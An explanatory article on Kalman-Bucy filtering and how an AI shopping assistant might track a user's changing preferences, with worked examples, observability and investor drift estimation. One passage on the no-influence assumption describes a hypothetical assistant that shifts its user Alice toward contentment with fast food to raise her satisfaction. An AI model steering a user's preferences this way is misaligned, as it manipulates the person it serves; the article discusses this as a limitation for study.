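# Kalman-Bucy filtering and the tracking of human preferences that change over time

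## Hidden preferences, observed choices and the tracking problem

The Kalman-Bucy filter estimates a hidden quantity that changes at random, using a stream of noisy measurements. In 1960, Rudolf Kalman published the version for measurements that arrive at separate moments. A year later, Kalman and Bucy solved the problem for continuous measurements in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*. In *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, Särkkä and Svensson (2023) list the Apollo 11 lunar module's guidance system and today's GPS receivers as uses of this family of filters. Investors use the same mathematics to infer an asset's expected rate of return from prices.

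A person's preferences look like a similar target. Suppose Nadia buys household goods through an AI assistant. When she signs up, she mostly wants low prices, but over the next two years she comes to care more about the environmental harm her purchases cause. No single event marks the change, and she never mentions it. The assistant sees only what she buys, which is a bit erratic because some weeks she is in a hurry and takes whatever is listed first. So an unusual purchase may be an early sign that her preferences are changing, or it may mean nothing.

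Can the recursive inference that tracks a spacecraft or a rate of return also track Nadia's preferences from her choices alone? Most work on fitting AI systems to human preferences doesn't address this problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques model a person with one fixed reward function, which gives outcomes a numerical score. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds the same assumption in personalised assistants, which take the preferences they currently infer for a user as their target.

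### From preferences to choices

Economists write a preference as a utility function, a rule that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes better. The simplest useful version is a weighted sum. Describe an option by its features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$, give each feature a weight, and add:

$$u = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_n\phi_n$$

The features are facts about the option that an observer can look up. The weights belong to the person and are the hidden state, the quantity the observer wants to estimate but never sees.

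Suppose Nadia chooses between two detergents. Detergent A costs 6 euros and does 1 unit of environmental harm, and detergent B costs 4 euros and does 3 units. Let price have a weight of $-1$ per euro and harm a weight of $-w$ per unit, so that $w$ is the number of euros she would pay to avoid one unit of harm. Her utilities are then $u_A = -6 - w$ and $u_B = -4 - 3w$, so $u_A - u_B = 2w - 2$. Detergent B has the higher utility by 1 at $w = 0.5$, and A has the higher utility by 1 at $w = 1.5$. Suppose $w$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 over the two years.

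If Nadia always took the option with the higher utility, her first green purchase would prove that $w$ had reached 1. People are not that regular. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and on average participants changed their answer to a repeated case about 6 to 20 percent of the time. The logistic choice rule makes room for this:

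$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(u_A - u_B))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the better option more reliably. With $\beta = 1$ and $w = 1.5$ the utility difference is 1, and the probability that Nadia buys the green detergent is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. She still buys the cheap one 27 percent of the time, even though her values haven't changed. With $\beta = 3$ the probability that she buys the green detergent rises to about 0.95.

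When the choice is between two options, statisticians call this rule the Bradley-Terry model. Keswani and colleagues applied it to their kidney cases, describing each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. In their version, the logarithm of the odds of choosing patient A is the weighted sum of the differences between the two patients' features, which is the same formula rearranged. The utility and the choice rule together make up the observation model, which gives the probability of each choice given the hidden state.

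### Bayes' rule as a recursion

The observation model runs from weights to choices. It supplies a conditional probability $p(y \mid w)$, the probability of the choice $y$ if the weight is $w$. The assistant needs the reverse, $p(w \mid y)$, and Bayes' rule provides it:

$$p(w \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior, what the assistant believed before the purchase, and $p(w \mid y)$ is the posterior, what it should believe afterwards. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

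For simplicity, suppose $w$ is either 0.5 or 1.5, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 on the higher value. Nadia then buys the green detergent. A shopper with the higher weight does so with probability 0.73, and a shopper with the lower weight does so with probability 0.27. The posterior probability of the higher weight is $0.2 \times 0.73$ divided by $0.2 \times 0.73 + 0.8 \times 0.27$, which is about 0.40, twice the starting probability.

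When the next purchase comes, the posterior from this one serves as the new prior. But Nadia's weight may have moved in the meantime, and the assistant has to allow for that before it looks at the new evidence. It needs a motion model, a rule that says how the hidden state changes from one moment to the next. Write $x_k$ for the hidden state at step $k$ and $y_{1:k}$ for all the observations up to and including that step. Each round then has a prediction and an update:

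$$p(x_k \mid y_{1:k-1}) = \int p(x_k \mid x_{k-1})\,p(x_{k-1} \mid y_{1:k-1})\,dx_{k-1}$$

$$p(x_k \mid y_{1:k}) \propto p(y_k \mid x_k)\,p(x_k \mid y_{1:k-1})$$

The prediction spreads the old belief out according to the motion model, and the update reweights the result by how likely the new observation is given each possible value of the state. This works if the next state depends only on the present one, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment.

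The recursion takes the same amount of computation at every step, however long Nadia's history is. In principle the assistant could instead apply Bayes' rule to her whole history at once, but, as Särkkä and Svensson explain, it would then have to estimate the entire path of her weight. Each new purchase would add another dimension to the problem and require a fresh calculation, which would eventually become too large for any computer to finish in time.

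Without the prediction step, an assistant can be slow to detect a change in preferences. Suppose Nadia makes 40 cheap purchases and then, her values having changed, only green ones. An assistant that treats her weight as constant multiplies the odds by $e$ for every green purchase and divides them by $e$ for every cheap one, regardless of order. It therefore needs 42 green purchases before it gives the higher weight a probability above one half. If the assistant instead assumes a 5 percent chance, between any two purchases, that her weight has switched to the other value, its confidence in the lower weight can't rise above a certain level, and three green purchases in a row are enough.

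Reacting this quickly also causes false alarms. If a shopper's weight is still 0.5, any three given purchases will all be green about 2 percent of the time, and after such a run the assistant will wrongly conclude that she has changed.

### Gaussians, Brownian motion and continuous change

Nadia's weight can take any value, so the assistant's belief about it is a curve. The Kalman filter uses one kind of curve, the bell-shaped Gaussian, or normal, distribution. Two numbers determine it: the mean, which is the centre of the bell, and the variance, which measures its width. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and about 95 percent of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean.

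Gaussian distributions are convenient because they remain Gaussian through the recursion. The sum of two independent Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. If the prior is Gaussian and the measurement is a linear function of the hidden state plus Gaussian noise, the posterior is also Gaussian. The observer can then describe the distribution exactly at each step with just a mean and a variance. For most other models, the exact distribution has no such short description, so the observer has to approximate it.

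The simplest model of how the hidden state moves is a random walk. Every week Nadia's weight changes by a small Gaussian step with mean zero and variance $Q$. These random steps are the process noise. After $n$ weeks their variances add up to $nQ$, so the weight's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time.

Brownian motion is what remains of a random walk when the steps become infinitely frequent and correspondingly small. It is a random path $W(t)$ with two defining properties: its change over any interval of length $\Delta t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\Delta t$, and its changes over intervals that do not overlap are independent. A stochastic differential equation uses it to describe a quantity that moves partly by rule and partly at random:

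$$dx = a\,dt + q\,dW$$

Over a short time $dt$, $x$ changes by the predictable amount $a\,dt$ plus a random amount with standard deviation $q\sqrt{dt}$. Dividing by $dt$ does not give an ordinary rate of change, because $\sqrt{dt}/dt$ grows without limit as $dt$ shrinks. A Brownian path is continuous but has no slope anywhere.

For Nadia, set $a = 0$ and $q = 0.5$, with time in years. Her weight typically moves by $0.5 \times \sqrt{1/52}$, about 0.07, in one week and by $0.5 \times \sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, over two years. A rise from 0.5 to 1.5 in that time is therefore large but not extraordinary. The predictable part, $a$, can also be nonzero. If $a = \kappa(\mu - x)$ with positive $\kappa$, the weight still varies randomly but tends to return towards a long-run level $\mu$.

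A filter can model changes in taste as random even if they are not. Särkkä and Svensson note that most systems to which people apply filters are not truly random, and that the randomness in the model represents what the modeller does not know. Nadia may have excellent reasons for every change of mind, but the assistant cannot see them, so it treats the changes as process noise.

An observer with a record of purchases can ask about different moments in time:

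- Filtering estimates the state now from the observations so far, $p(x_k \mid y_{1:k})$. What does Nadia want today?
- Smoothing estimates a past state, and also uses what came after it, $p(x_k \mid y_{1:T})$ with $T > k$. How much did she care about environmental harm last March, given everything she has bought since?
- Prediction estimates a future state, $p(x_{k+n} \mid y_{1:k})$. What will she want next spring?

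An assistant that has to fill a shopping basket today needs the filtering estimate. A researcher who wants to know when Nadia's values changed should use smoothing, because the purchases that follow a change are the best evidence of when it happened.

### The proposed correspondence

In finance, the hidden state is an asset's expected rate of return, or return drift. The investor sees realized returns, which are the return drift plus a lot of noise. The proposal is to replace the return drift with a person's preference weights and keep the rest of the model.

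| Part of the model | Investor's problem | Assistant's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Investor | Assistant |
| Hidden state | Return drift | Preference weights |
| Observation | Price returns | Choices |
| Observation noise | Market noise | Inconsistent choice |
| Motion model | How the return drift wanders | How the preference weights wander |

Roboticists have already built something close to the right-hand column. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) considers a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee while its user pushes it away from a laptop. The user's reward is a weighted sum of features of the arm's path. The weights are the hidden state, with process noise, and each push is a noisy measurement of them. Because the path a user wants is not a linear function of the weights, the paper uses an extended Kalman filter, which replaces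 a curved observation model with its tangent line at the current estimate. Unlike with earlier methods, the robot also learns how unsure it should be, so it can be confident about the laptop while having no idea whether the user minds coffee above the table.

That precedent resembles Nadia's case more in its mathematics than in its circumstances. Losey and O'Malley describe preferences as "noisily constant" and add process noise because people may not know exactly what they want, not to model a change of values over two years. The robot also learns something about every feature at once from a corrected path, whereas the assistant learns from a purchase only which of two options was chosen.

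Whether the correspondence holds depends on what the Kalman-Bucy filter takes for granted:

1. The measurement is linear, a fixed multiple of the hidden state plus noise.
2. The noise is Gaussian.
3. The observer knows the model of change, including how large the process noise is.
4. The observer has no influence on the hidden state.

Kalman and Bucy set up their problem this way. A linear system driven only by white noise (the formal rate of change of Brownian motion) generates the hidden state, which they call the message. The observed signal is a linear function of the message plus more white noise, and the observer knows all the coefficients and variances. Their filter has the smallest expected squared error of any linear estimator even if the Gaussian assumption fails, and of any estimator at all if it holds.

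Nadia's purchases fit the assumption of linearity poorly, because each purchase is a yes or a no, and its probability follows an S-shaped curve in her weight. The noise is not Gaussian either, since a yes-or-no outcome cannot have a bell-shaped error. The model of change assumes a 5 percent chance of a switch between purchases, but that figure was made up. If it were 0.1 percent, the assistant would need seven green purchases in a row instead of three, and the filter provides no way to determine which figure is right for Nadia.

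The assumption of no influence is harmless for a radar, which does not move the aircraft it tracks, and nearly harmless for a small investor. An assistant differs because it decides what Nadia sees. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that interaction partly constructs preferences and concluding that the target is neither fixed nor independent of the system. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about health raises that satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does, and in the end Alice is content with fast food. A filter run on her later orders could estimate her new preference correctly, but the estimate would not show how much of the change the assistant caused.

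## How the Kalman-Bucy filter works

Purchases are awkward measurements, so this example uses an easier one for now. Once a week the assistant asks Nadia how many euros she would pay to avoid one unit of environmental harm. Her answers scatter around her true weight because she doesn't think very hard about them. Each measurement is therefore the hidden state plus noise, which is the case the filter handles exactly.

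Norbert Wiener and Andrei Kolmogorov developed an older solution to this kind of problem in the 1940s. They solved an integral equation to find how much weight to give each past measurement, and in its usual form their method assumed an endless record whose statistics never changed. Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, instead described the hidden quantity by its state at each moment and updated the estimate one measurement at a time. Bucy was working independently on the continuous version. Kalman and Bucy recall that when they learned of each other's work, they soon saw that they had reached the same main conclusion by different methods.

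### One week of the discrete filter

Let $x_k$ be Nadia's weight in week $k$ and $y_k$ her answer:

$$x_k = x_{k-1} + w_k, \qquad y_k = x_k + v_k$$

The process noise $w_k$ has variance $Q$ and the observation noise $v_k$ has variance $R$. Both are Gaussian with mean zero, and each draw is independent of all the others. After last week's answer, the assistant's belief is Gaussian with mean $m_{k-1}$ and variance $P_{k-1}$.

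The prediction step carries this belief forward by a week:

$$m_k^- = m_{k-1}, \qquad P_k^- = P_{k-1} + Q$$

The minus sign marks a value from before the new answer arrives. The mean stays the same because a random walk is as likely to go up as down, but the variance grows because Nadia may have changed a little. If the motion model also multiplied the state by a factor $F$ every week, the mean would become $Fm_{k-1}$ and the variance $F^2P_{k-1} + Q$.

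In the update step, Bayes' rule multiplies two bell curves, the prediction and the likelihood of the answer. As a function of $x$, the product is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x - m_k^-)^2}{2P_k^-} - \frac{(y_k - x)^2}{2R}\right)$$

The exponent is still quadratic in $x$, so the result is another Gaussian. Collecting the terms in $x^2$ and $x$ gives its variance and its mean:

$$\frac{1}{P_k} = \frac{1}{P_k^-} + \frac{1}{R}, \qquad m_k = P_k\left(\frac{m_k^-}{P_k^-} + \frac{y_k}{R}\right)$$

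One over a variance is a precision. Precisions add, and the new mean is an average of the prediction and the answer, weighted by their precisions. The same two equations look more like an algorithm after some rearranging:

$$m_k = m_k^- + K_k(y_k - m_k^-), \qquad K_k = \frac{P_k^-}{P_k^- + R}, \qquad P_k = (1 - K_k)P_k^-$$

The difference $y_k - m_k^-$ is the innovation, the part of Nadia's answer that the assistant did not expect. The gain $K_k$ determines how much of the innovation the assistant accepts. The assistant mostly adopts her latest answer when the gain is near 1 and mostly ignores it when the gain is near 0. The gain equals $P_k/R$.

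For example, suppose the prediction is 0.5 euros with variance 0.25, $R = 1$, and Nadia says 2 euros. The gain is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$ and the innovation is 1.5, so the estimate rises by 0.3 to 0.8. The precision rises from 4 to 5, so the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.2.

A second derivation gives the same gain without assuming bell curves. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) treats the prediction and the measurement as two estimates of one quantity with uncorrelated errors. If the measurement gets weight $K$ and the prediction gets $1-K$, the error of the combined estimate has variance $(1-K)^2P^- + K^2R$. Setting the derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives $K = P^-/(P^- + R)$. This derivation uses only variances, which matters below for what the filter can guarantee.

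### Continuous time

Kalman and Bucy let the measurements flow without a break. For a single hidden quantity, the system in modern notation is

$$dx = a\,x\,dt + q\,dB, \qquad dy = c\,x\,dt + r\,dW$$

where $B$ and $W$ are independent Brownian motions. The predictable part of the movement is now proportional to $x$ itself: a negative $a$ pulls the state back towards zero, a positive $a$ pushes it away, and $a = 0$ leaves a pure random walk. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the state shows up in the measurement. The observed quantity $y$ is a running total, so the news over a short time is its change, $dy$.

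To get from the discrete filter to the continuous one, look at an interval of length $\Delta t$. The change in $y$ divided by $\Delta t$ is a measurement of $cx$ with noise variance $r^2/\Delta t$. Over a very short interval it is almost worthless, but there are a great many such intervals. For a measurement of $cx$ the discrete gain is $cP^-/(c^2P^- + R)$, and putting $R = r^2/\Delta t$ turns it into roughly $(Pc/r^2)\Delta t$ when $\Delta t$ is small. In the limit the estimate follows

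$$dm = a\,m\,dt + K(dy - c\,m\,dt), \qquad K = \frac{Pc}{r^2}$$

The prediction step, $a\,m\,dt$, moves the estimate according to the motion model. The term in brackets, called the innovation, is the observed change in $y$ minus the change the assistant expected. The gain rises with the assistant's uncertainty $P$ and falls with the noise $r^2$.

That leaves $P$. Over the interval, prediction changes the variance by about $(2aP + q^2)\Delta t$, and the update removes about $(c^2P^2/r^2)\Delta t$. Together they give the Riccati equation, which Kalman and Bucy called the variance equation:

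$$\frac{dP}{dt} = 2aP + q^2 - \frac{c^2P^2}{r^2}$$

- $2aP$ is the effect of the motion model on errors that already exist. With negative $a$ an old error fades by itself, because the state and the estimate both head for zero.
- $q^2$ is the fresh uncertainty from the state's random movement.
- $c^2P^2/r^2$ is the uncertainty that the measurements remove. It contains $P^2$ because an unsure observer both reacts more strongly to a measurement and has more error to get rid of.

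Neither $y$ nor $m$ appears in the equation. Bishop and Del Moral (2020), in *On the Mathematical Theory of Ensemble (Linear-Gaussian) Kalman-Bucy Filtering*, single this out as an important property of the linear-Gaussian case. The assistant could therefore work out today how sure it will be about Nadia next March, before hearing any of her answers. The discrete update shows why, since each answer raises the precision by $1/R$ whatever she says.

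This is convenient for computation but rather odd as a picture of learning. Suppose that in the earlier example Nadia had answered 12 euros instead of 2. The estimate would jump by 2.3, to 2.8, and the variance would still fall to 0.2, as it would after an ordinary answer. Most people would become less sure after an answer like that. The estimate jumps because the correction is linear and has no upper limit. *Optimally (Distributional-)Robust Kalman Filtering* (2010) identifies this as a weakness, because a single wild measurement can move the estimate any distance.

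### The steady state and its memory

As long as the measurements keep carrying information about the state, the variance settles at a level where they remove uncertainty as fast as the movement adds it. For a random walk measured directly, $a = 0$ and $c = 1$, and setting $dP/dt$ to zero gives

$$0 = q^2 - \frac{P^2}{r^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = qr, \qquad K = \frac{q}{r}$$

With any starting variance other than $qr$, the ratio $(P - qr)/(P + qr)$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2qt/r}$, so the assistant's initial uncertainty soon stops mattering.

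Kalman and Bucy solved the case with $a \neq 0$ as their first example. For $c = 1$, the steady variance is $r^2\left(a + \sqrt{a^2 + q^2/r^2}\right)$, and errors in the estimate decay at the rate $\sqrt{a^2 + q^2/r^2}$. That rate is positive even if $a$ is positive, so the filter can track a hidden state that grows without bound.

With the gain fixed, the estimate for the random walk obeys $dm = K(dy - m\,dt)$, and its solution is

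$$m(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} K e^{-K(t-s)}\,dy(s)$$

The filter's estimate is an exponentially weighted average of all past measurements. A measurement's weight falls to 37 percent of its initial value after a time $1/K = r/q$, which is the filter's memory. A rough argument gives the same timescale. An average over the last $T$ units of time has a noise variance of $r^2/T$, while the state has moved by an amount with variance of order $q^2T$ since the oldest data came in. A longer window therefore reduces the noise but includes more outdated data. The two variances are equal at $T = r/q$.

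In this simplest case, the filter reduces to exponentially weighted forecasting, which forecasters were already using without any theory of hidden states. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* uses a Kalman filter to reproduce the economist John Muth's classic findings about these forecasts. Muth identified the random walk plus noise as the kind of process for which such a forecast is the best possible one. The filter adds a reason for choosing one rate of forgetting over another, and a variance for the estimate.

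### A worked example

Return to weekly answers, with $Q = 0.01$ and $R = 1$. Nadia's weight typically moves by 0.1 euros a week, a bit faster than in the earlier illustration of Brownian motion, and her answers typically miss it by a whole euro. In the steady state, one round of prediction and update must leave the variance where it started. For the variance before the update, that condition is a quadratic equation with the solution

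$$P^- = \frac{Q + \sqrt{Q^2 + 4QR}}{2} \approx 0.105$$

The gain is $0.105/1.105$, or about 0.095, and since $P = KR$ the variance after the update is also about 0.095. The typical error is then 0.31 euros, under a third of the error in a single answer.

The latest answer gets a weight of 0.095, the one before it gets $0.095 \times 0.905$, and each earlier answer gets 0.905 times the weight of the one after it. After ten weeks, an answer's weight has dropped to 37 percent of its initial value, and the ten most recent answers together carry 63 percent of the total weight. The filter's memory is therefore about ten observations long. The continuous formula gives exactly ten ($r/q = 1/0.1$).

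The gain takes time to reach its final value. For an assistant that starts out knowing nothing, the gain is 1 for the first answer, 0.50 for the second, 0.13 for the tenth and 0.099 for the twentieth. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) accordingly describes the one-dimensional Kalman filter as an exponentially weighted average whose smoothing factor changes over time. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) notes that the gain approaches its final value exponentially fast under standard conditions. Exponential convergence can still be slow. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) compares the two methods and finds that the start-up phase is longest when the process noise is tiny.

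With no process noise, the start-up phase never ends. The gain at the $k$th answer is $1/k$, so the estimate is the plain average of all Nadia's answers, and new answers eventually have almost no effect on it. The same fault made the assistant with a constant-weight model wait for 42 green purchases.

### Setting the process noise wrong

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows $Q$. But nobody can tell it how much Nadia's values change over time, and *Two novel costs for determining the tuning parameters of the Kalman Filter* (2011) reports that the choice of $Q$ is considered the most critical part of tuning a filter. (Estimating $Q$ from the data is a separate problem with its own difficulties.) Suppose the true value is 0.01 but the assistant uses 0.001 or 0.1.

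The filter's own variance is no guide to the damage, because the filter computes it from the wrong $Q$. The real error has to come from a separate calculation, and *Quantification of mismatch error in randomly switching linear state-space models* (2020) shows how to do this for a filter with the wrong motion model: put the gain from the wrong model into the equations of the true one. Here the error $e_k = x_k - m_k$ follows

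$$e_k = (1-K)(e_{k-1} + w_k) - Kv_k$$

In the steady state its mean square is

$$\frac{(1-K)^2Q + K^2R}{K(2-K)}$$

with the true $Q$ and $R$. The first term in the numerator is lag, the movement that the estimate hasn't caught up with. The second is noise that leaked in from the answers.

| Assumed $Q$ | Gain | Memory in observations | Variance the filter computes | Actual mean squared error | Share due to lag |
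|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (too small) | 0.031 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.169 | 91% |
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.095 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 48% |
| 0.1 (too large) | 0.270 | 3 | 0.270 | 0.168 | 7% |

Both mistakes raise the mean squared error by about three quarters, a fairly small increase given that $Q$ is off by a factor of ten. If $Q$ is too small, the estimate is smooth but slow to reflect changes in Nadia's preferences. A $Q$ that is too large makes the estimate respond quickly but jump around, and the assistant will keep mistaking her careless answers for new values.

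The larger difference is in the reported uncertainty. When $Q$ is too small, the actual mean squared error is more than five times the variance the filter computes, and an interval that should contain Nadia's true weight 95 percent of the time contains it only about 60 percent of the time. When $Q$ is too large, it does so about 99 percent of the time. If the assistant acts on its own when it is confident and asks Nadia when it isn't, setting $Q$ too small seems clearly worse, because the assistant will confidently buy things based on preferences she no longer has, rather than ask her too many questions.

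Nadia's weight rose from 0.5 to 1.5 over two years, which was not a random walk either. If the rise was steady, it was about 0.0096 euros a week. *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (2025) derives error formulas for states that follow a fixed path instead of a random one. When the weight climbs steadily by $b$ per week, the estimate eventually trails it by $b(1-K)/K$ on average. This lag is 0.09 euros with the correct gain, which hardly matters, but 0.30 euros when $Q$ is ten times too small. That is nearly a third of the whole change, and the gap won't close until her weight stops changing.

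### What the filter guarantees

The filter does not require Gaussian noise, one of the assumptions listed earlier. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021) omits it from the conditions for optimality, but adds that the observer must know the distribution of the initial state. However, the meaning of "optimal" depends on whether the noise is Gaussian.

If the noise and the initial state are Gaussian, the filter gives the full posterior distribution of the state, so no other method can extract more information from the measurements. Kalman and Bucy add that in this case the same estimate is also best under many error penalties besides squared error. Bishop and Del Moral (2016) write in *On the Stability of Kalman-Bucy Diffusion Processes* that the Kalman-Bucy filter is generally the only exact Bayesian filter for continuous states that needs only a finite set of numbers.

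If the noise isn't Gaussian but has finite variance, the filter gives only the best linear estimate, which is the best among weighted sums of the measurements (plus a constant). In *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, Uhlmann and Julier (2024) complain that people often overlook this guarantee and drop the filter for supposedly more general methods because their noise isn't Gaussian. They are right that the guarantee still holds. The variance $P$ is also still the correct mean squared error over all possible measurement records, but it is no longer the uncertainty given the actual record, and the Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $P$ is no longer the posterior.

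*Observer-Side Parameter Estimation For Adaptive Control* (2017) warns that without Gaussian beliefs, even the best linear observer may be a very bad one. Suppose Nadia's answers are exactly right 99 percent of the time and 10 euros too high or too low the other 1 percent. The noise has mean zero and variance $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, the same $R$ as before, so the Kalman filter uses the same gain of 0.095 and has the same mean squared error of 0.095. A crude rule does far better: accept her answer unless it is more than 5 euros from the last accepted one. Its estimate is exactly right in 99 weeks out of 100 and about 0.1 euros off in the remaining one, for a mean squared error of about 0.0001. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the rule is not linear.

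### Observability

Some failures have nothing to do with noise. Suppose Nadia has two weights, $x_1$ for environmental harm and $x_2$ for the working conditions of the people who make the product. The shop's certified products are better on both counts, by one unit each, and the assistant only ever asks how much extra she would pay for a certified product. Every answer then measures the sum:

$$y_k = x_1 + x_2 + v_k$$

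If she says 2 euros, she may care only about the environment, only about the workers, or about both equally. Asking her the same question again wouldn't show which, even if her answers were perfectly accurate.

A system is observable if its measurements, without noise, would determine its state. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, distinguishes unobservability from ordinary uncertainty using two vehicles that start from a known point. The first has a speedometer, which is never perfectly accurate, but the driver can use it to work out the speed and, by adding that up over time, the position. The second has no motion sensor. Its speed and position are unobservable because nothing the driver can measure depends on them.

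With two hidden quantities, $m$ becomes a pair of estimates and $P$ a covariance matrix, which also records how the two errors are related. Suppose Nadia's weights start out independent, each with a variance of 1. The sum and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ then each have a variance of 2. Her answers reduce the variance of the sum but don't affect that of the difference. If her weights never change, the variance of each one falls from 1 toward 0.5 but never below it, however many answers she gives. If both weights follow random walks with $Q = 0.01$, the variance of the difference grows by 0.02 every week. After 100 weeks and 100 answers, the assistant's estimate of the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.36 euros, but the variance of each weight is about 1.03, slightly more than before the first question.

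Kalman and Bucy give a test for observability that needs no simulation. It uses the motion model, written as a matrix $A$, and the observation model, written as a row $C$. A system with two hidden quantities is observable if the matrix with rows $C$ and $CA$ has rank 2, which means that neither row is a multiple of the other. Here $C = (1, 1)$, and $A$ is zero because both weights are random walks, so the second row is $(0, 0)$ and the system is not observable. In one of Kalman and Bucy's examples, an unobservable system leaves the variance equation with either no equilibrium or infinitely many. The same is true of Nadia's two weights, where the equation has no equilibrium with process noise and infinitely many without it.

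The second row of the test shows that an observer can sometimes learn from changes over time what a single measurement can't reveal. In another of their examples, an observer measures only the position of a particle, with noise, and still learns its velocity, because the velocity determines how the position changes. Something similar could work for Nadia if her concern for workers came from a documentary and faded at a known rate $\kappa$, while her concern for the environment did not fade. Then $CA$ would be $(0, -\kappa)$ and the system would pass. The assistant would attribute the part of the sum that fades to the documentary and the rest to the environment. But that division depends entirely on the assumed rates, and the assistant can't tell from the answers alone whether it has assigned them to the right weights.

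A better remedy is to change the measurement. As long as every product in the shop is better or worse on both counts together, the assistant needs only the sum of the two weights to fill Nadia's basket well. It needs the separate weights once the shop sells a detergent that is clean but made in a sweatshop. One question about that detergent measures $x_1$ by itself, and together with the old question it makes both weights observable.

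## How investors estimate a hidden rate of return

An investor can see a share's price at any moment, but not its return drift, the rate at which the price would grow if luck played no part. The return drift also changes, because interest rates, dividends and the state of the economy change. The standard model has one equation for what the investor sees and another for what stays hidden:

$$dR = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW, \qquad d\mu = \kappa(\bar\mu - \mu)\,dt + q\,dB$$

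Here $dR$ is the percentage change in the price over a short time $dt$, and the volatility $\sigma$ measures the market noise. The return drift $\mu$ tends to move back towards a long-run level $\bar\mu$, like Nadia's weight in the mean-reverting case. For now, $W$ and $B$ are independent Brownian motions.

This is the Kalman-Bucy problem with new letters. The hidden state is $\mu$, the observation noise $r$ is now $\sigma$, and the motion model has $a = -\kappa$ and a long-run level other than zero. The filter is therefore

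$$dm = \kappa(\bar\mu - m)\,dt + \frac{P}{\sigma^2}(dR - m\,dt), \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = q^2 - 2\kappa P - \frac{P^2}{\sigma^2}$$

*Expert Opinions and Logarithmic Utility Maximization in a Market with Gaussian Drift* (Gabih, Kondakji and colleagues, 2014) uses these equations and gives the full solution for $P$. In the long run, $P$ approaches $\sigma^2\left(\sqrt{\kappa^2 + q^2/\sigma^2} - \kappa\right)$.

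### How little prices reveal

Suppose $\sigma = 0.20$, $q = 0.04$ and $\kappa = 0.2$ per year. An investor who knows these numbers but has no price data can only estimate $\mu$ as $\bar\mu$, with variance $q^2/2\kappa = 0.004$ and a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to 6.1 points after one year of watching prices and to 5.8 after five, where it stays however long the investor keeps watching.

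The gain, $P/\sigma^2$, is only about 0.083 a year. If the price rises by 10 percentage points more in a month than the investor expected, which is a big surprise, the estimate of the return drift goes up by 0.8 points. Solving the filter equation in the steady state shows where the estimate comes from:

$$m = 0.71\,\bar\mu + 0.29 \times (\text{weighted average of past returns})$$

The filter's memory is about three and a half years, and most of the estimate comes from the long-run level the investor assumed at the start.

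Investors learn so little from prices because the return drift accumulates in proportion to time, while the noise grows in proportion to the square root of time. A return drift of 8 percent a year adds about 0.03 percentage points on a trading day, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Checking the price more often doesn't help, because the noise in the average return over ten years depends only on the values of $W$ at the start and end.

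If $\mu$ were constant, its estimate after $T$ years would have a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, and the investor would need 400 years of data to reduce it to one percentage point. Gabih, Kondakji and Wunderlich (2023), in *Power Utility Maximization with Expert Opinions at Fixed Arrival Times*, call reasonable precision from prices alone "almost impossible" for this reason, citing an analysis by Rogers. Estimation is even harder when $\mu$ changes over time, because old data become outdated. The noise in a five-year average return is about 9 percentage points, which is more than the 6.3 points by which $\mu$ typically strays from $\bar\mu$.

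Volatility, by contrast, can be estimated more precisely by using more frequent prices. The investor squares each day's return and adds up the squares. The return drift contributes almost nothing to this sum, because its daily effect is tiny and squaring makes it even smaller, so the sum over a year is close to $\sigma^2$. The limit of the sum as the intervals shrink is called the quadratic variation of the path. In this model, the investor can estimate the volatility of 20 percent from one year of daily prices with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points, and using minute-by-minute prices reduces the error to about 0.05. The investor can thus estimate the size of the observation noise closely from the price path, but Nadia's assistant cannot use this method because it cannot divide a purchase into smaller and smaller pieces.

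The result also depends on the assumption that $W$ and $B$ are independent. Colaneri, Herzel and Nicolosi (2019), in *The value of knowing the market price of risk*, allow a correlation $\rho$ between them, which changes the gain to $(P + \rho\sigma q)/\sigma^2$. Suppose $\rho = -0.5$ in the example, so that good price shocks tend to coincide with falls in the return drift. A high return is then evidence both that $\mu$ was high and that it has just fallen. With these numbers the two effects cancel exactly in the long run, so the gain is zero, an investor learns nothing from prices, and the standard deviation is back at 6.3 points.

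### Filter first, then invest

The investor uses the estimate to decide how much of the asset to hold. In 1986, Detemple, Dothan and Feldman, and Gennotte each published a paper on economies in which people cannot observe expected returns or productivity directly. All three papers split the problem into two stages. The investor first estimates the hidden quantity, then chooses investments as if the estimate were an observable variable. Gennotte had already called this result "a separation theorem" in the subtitle of a 1984 MIT working paper, *Continuous time production economies under incomplete information I*.

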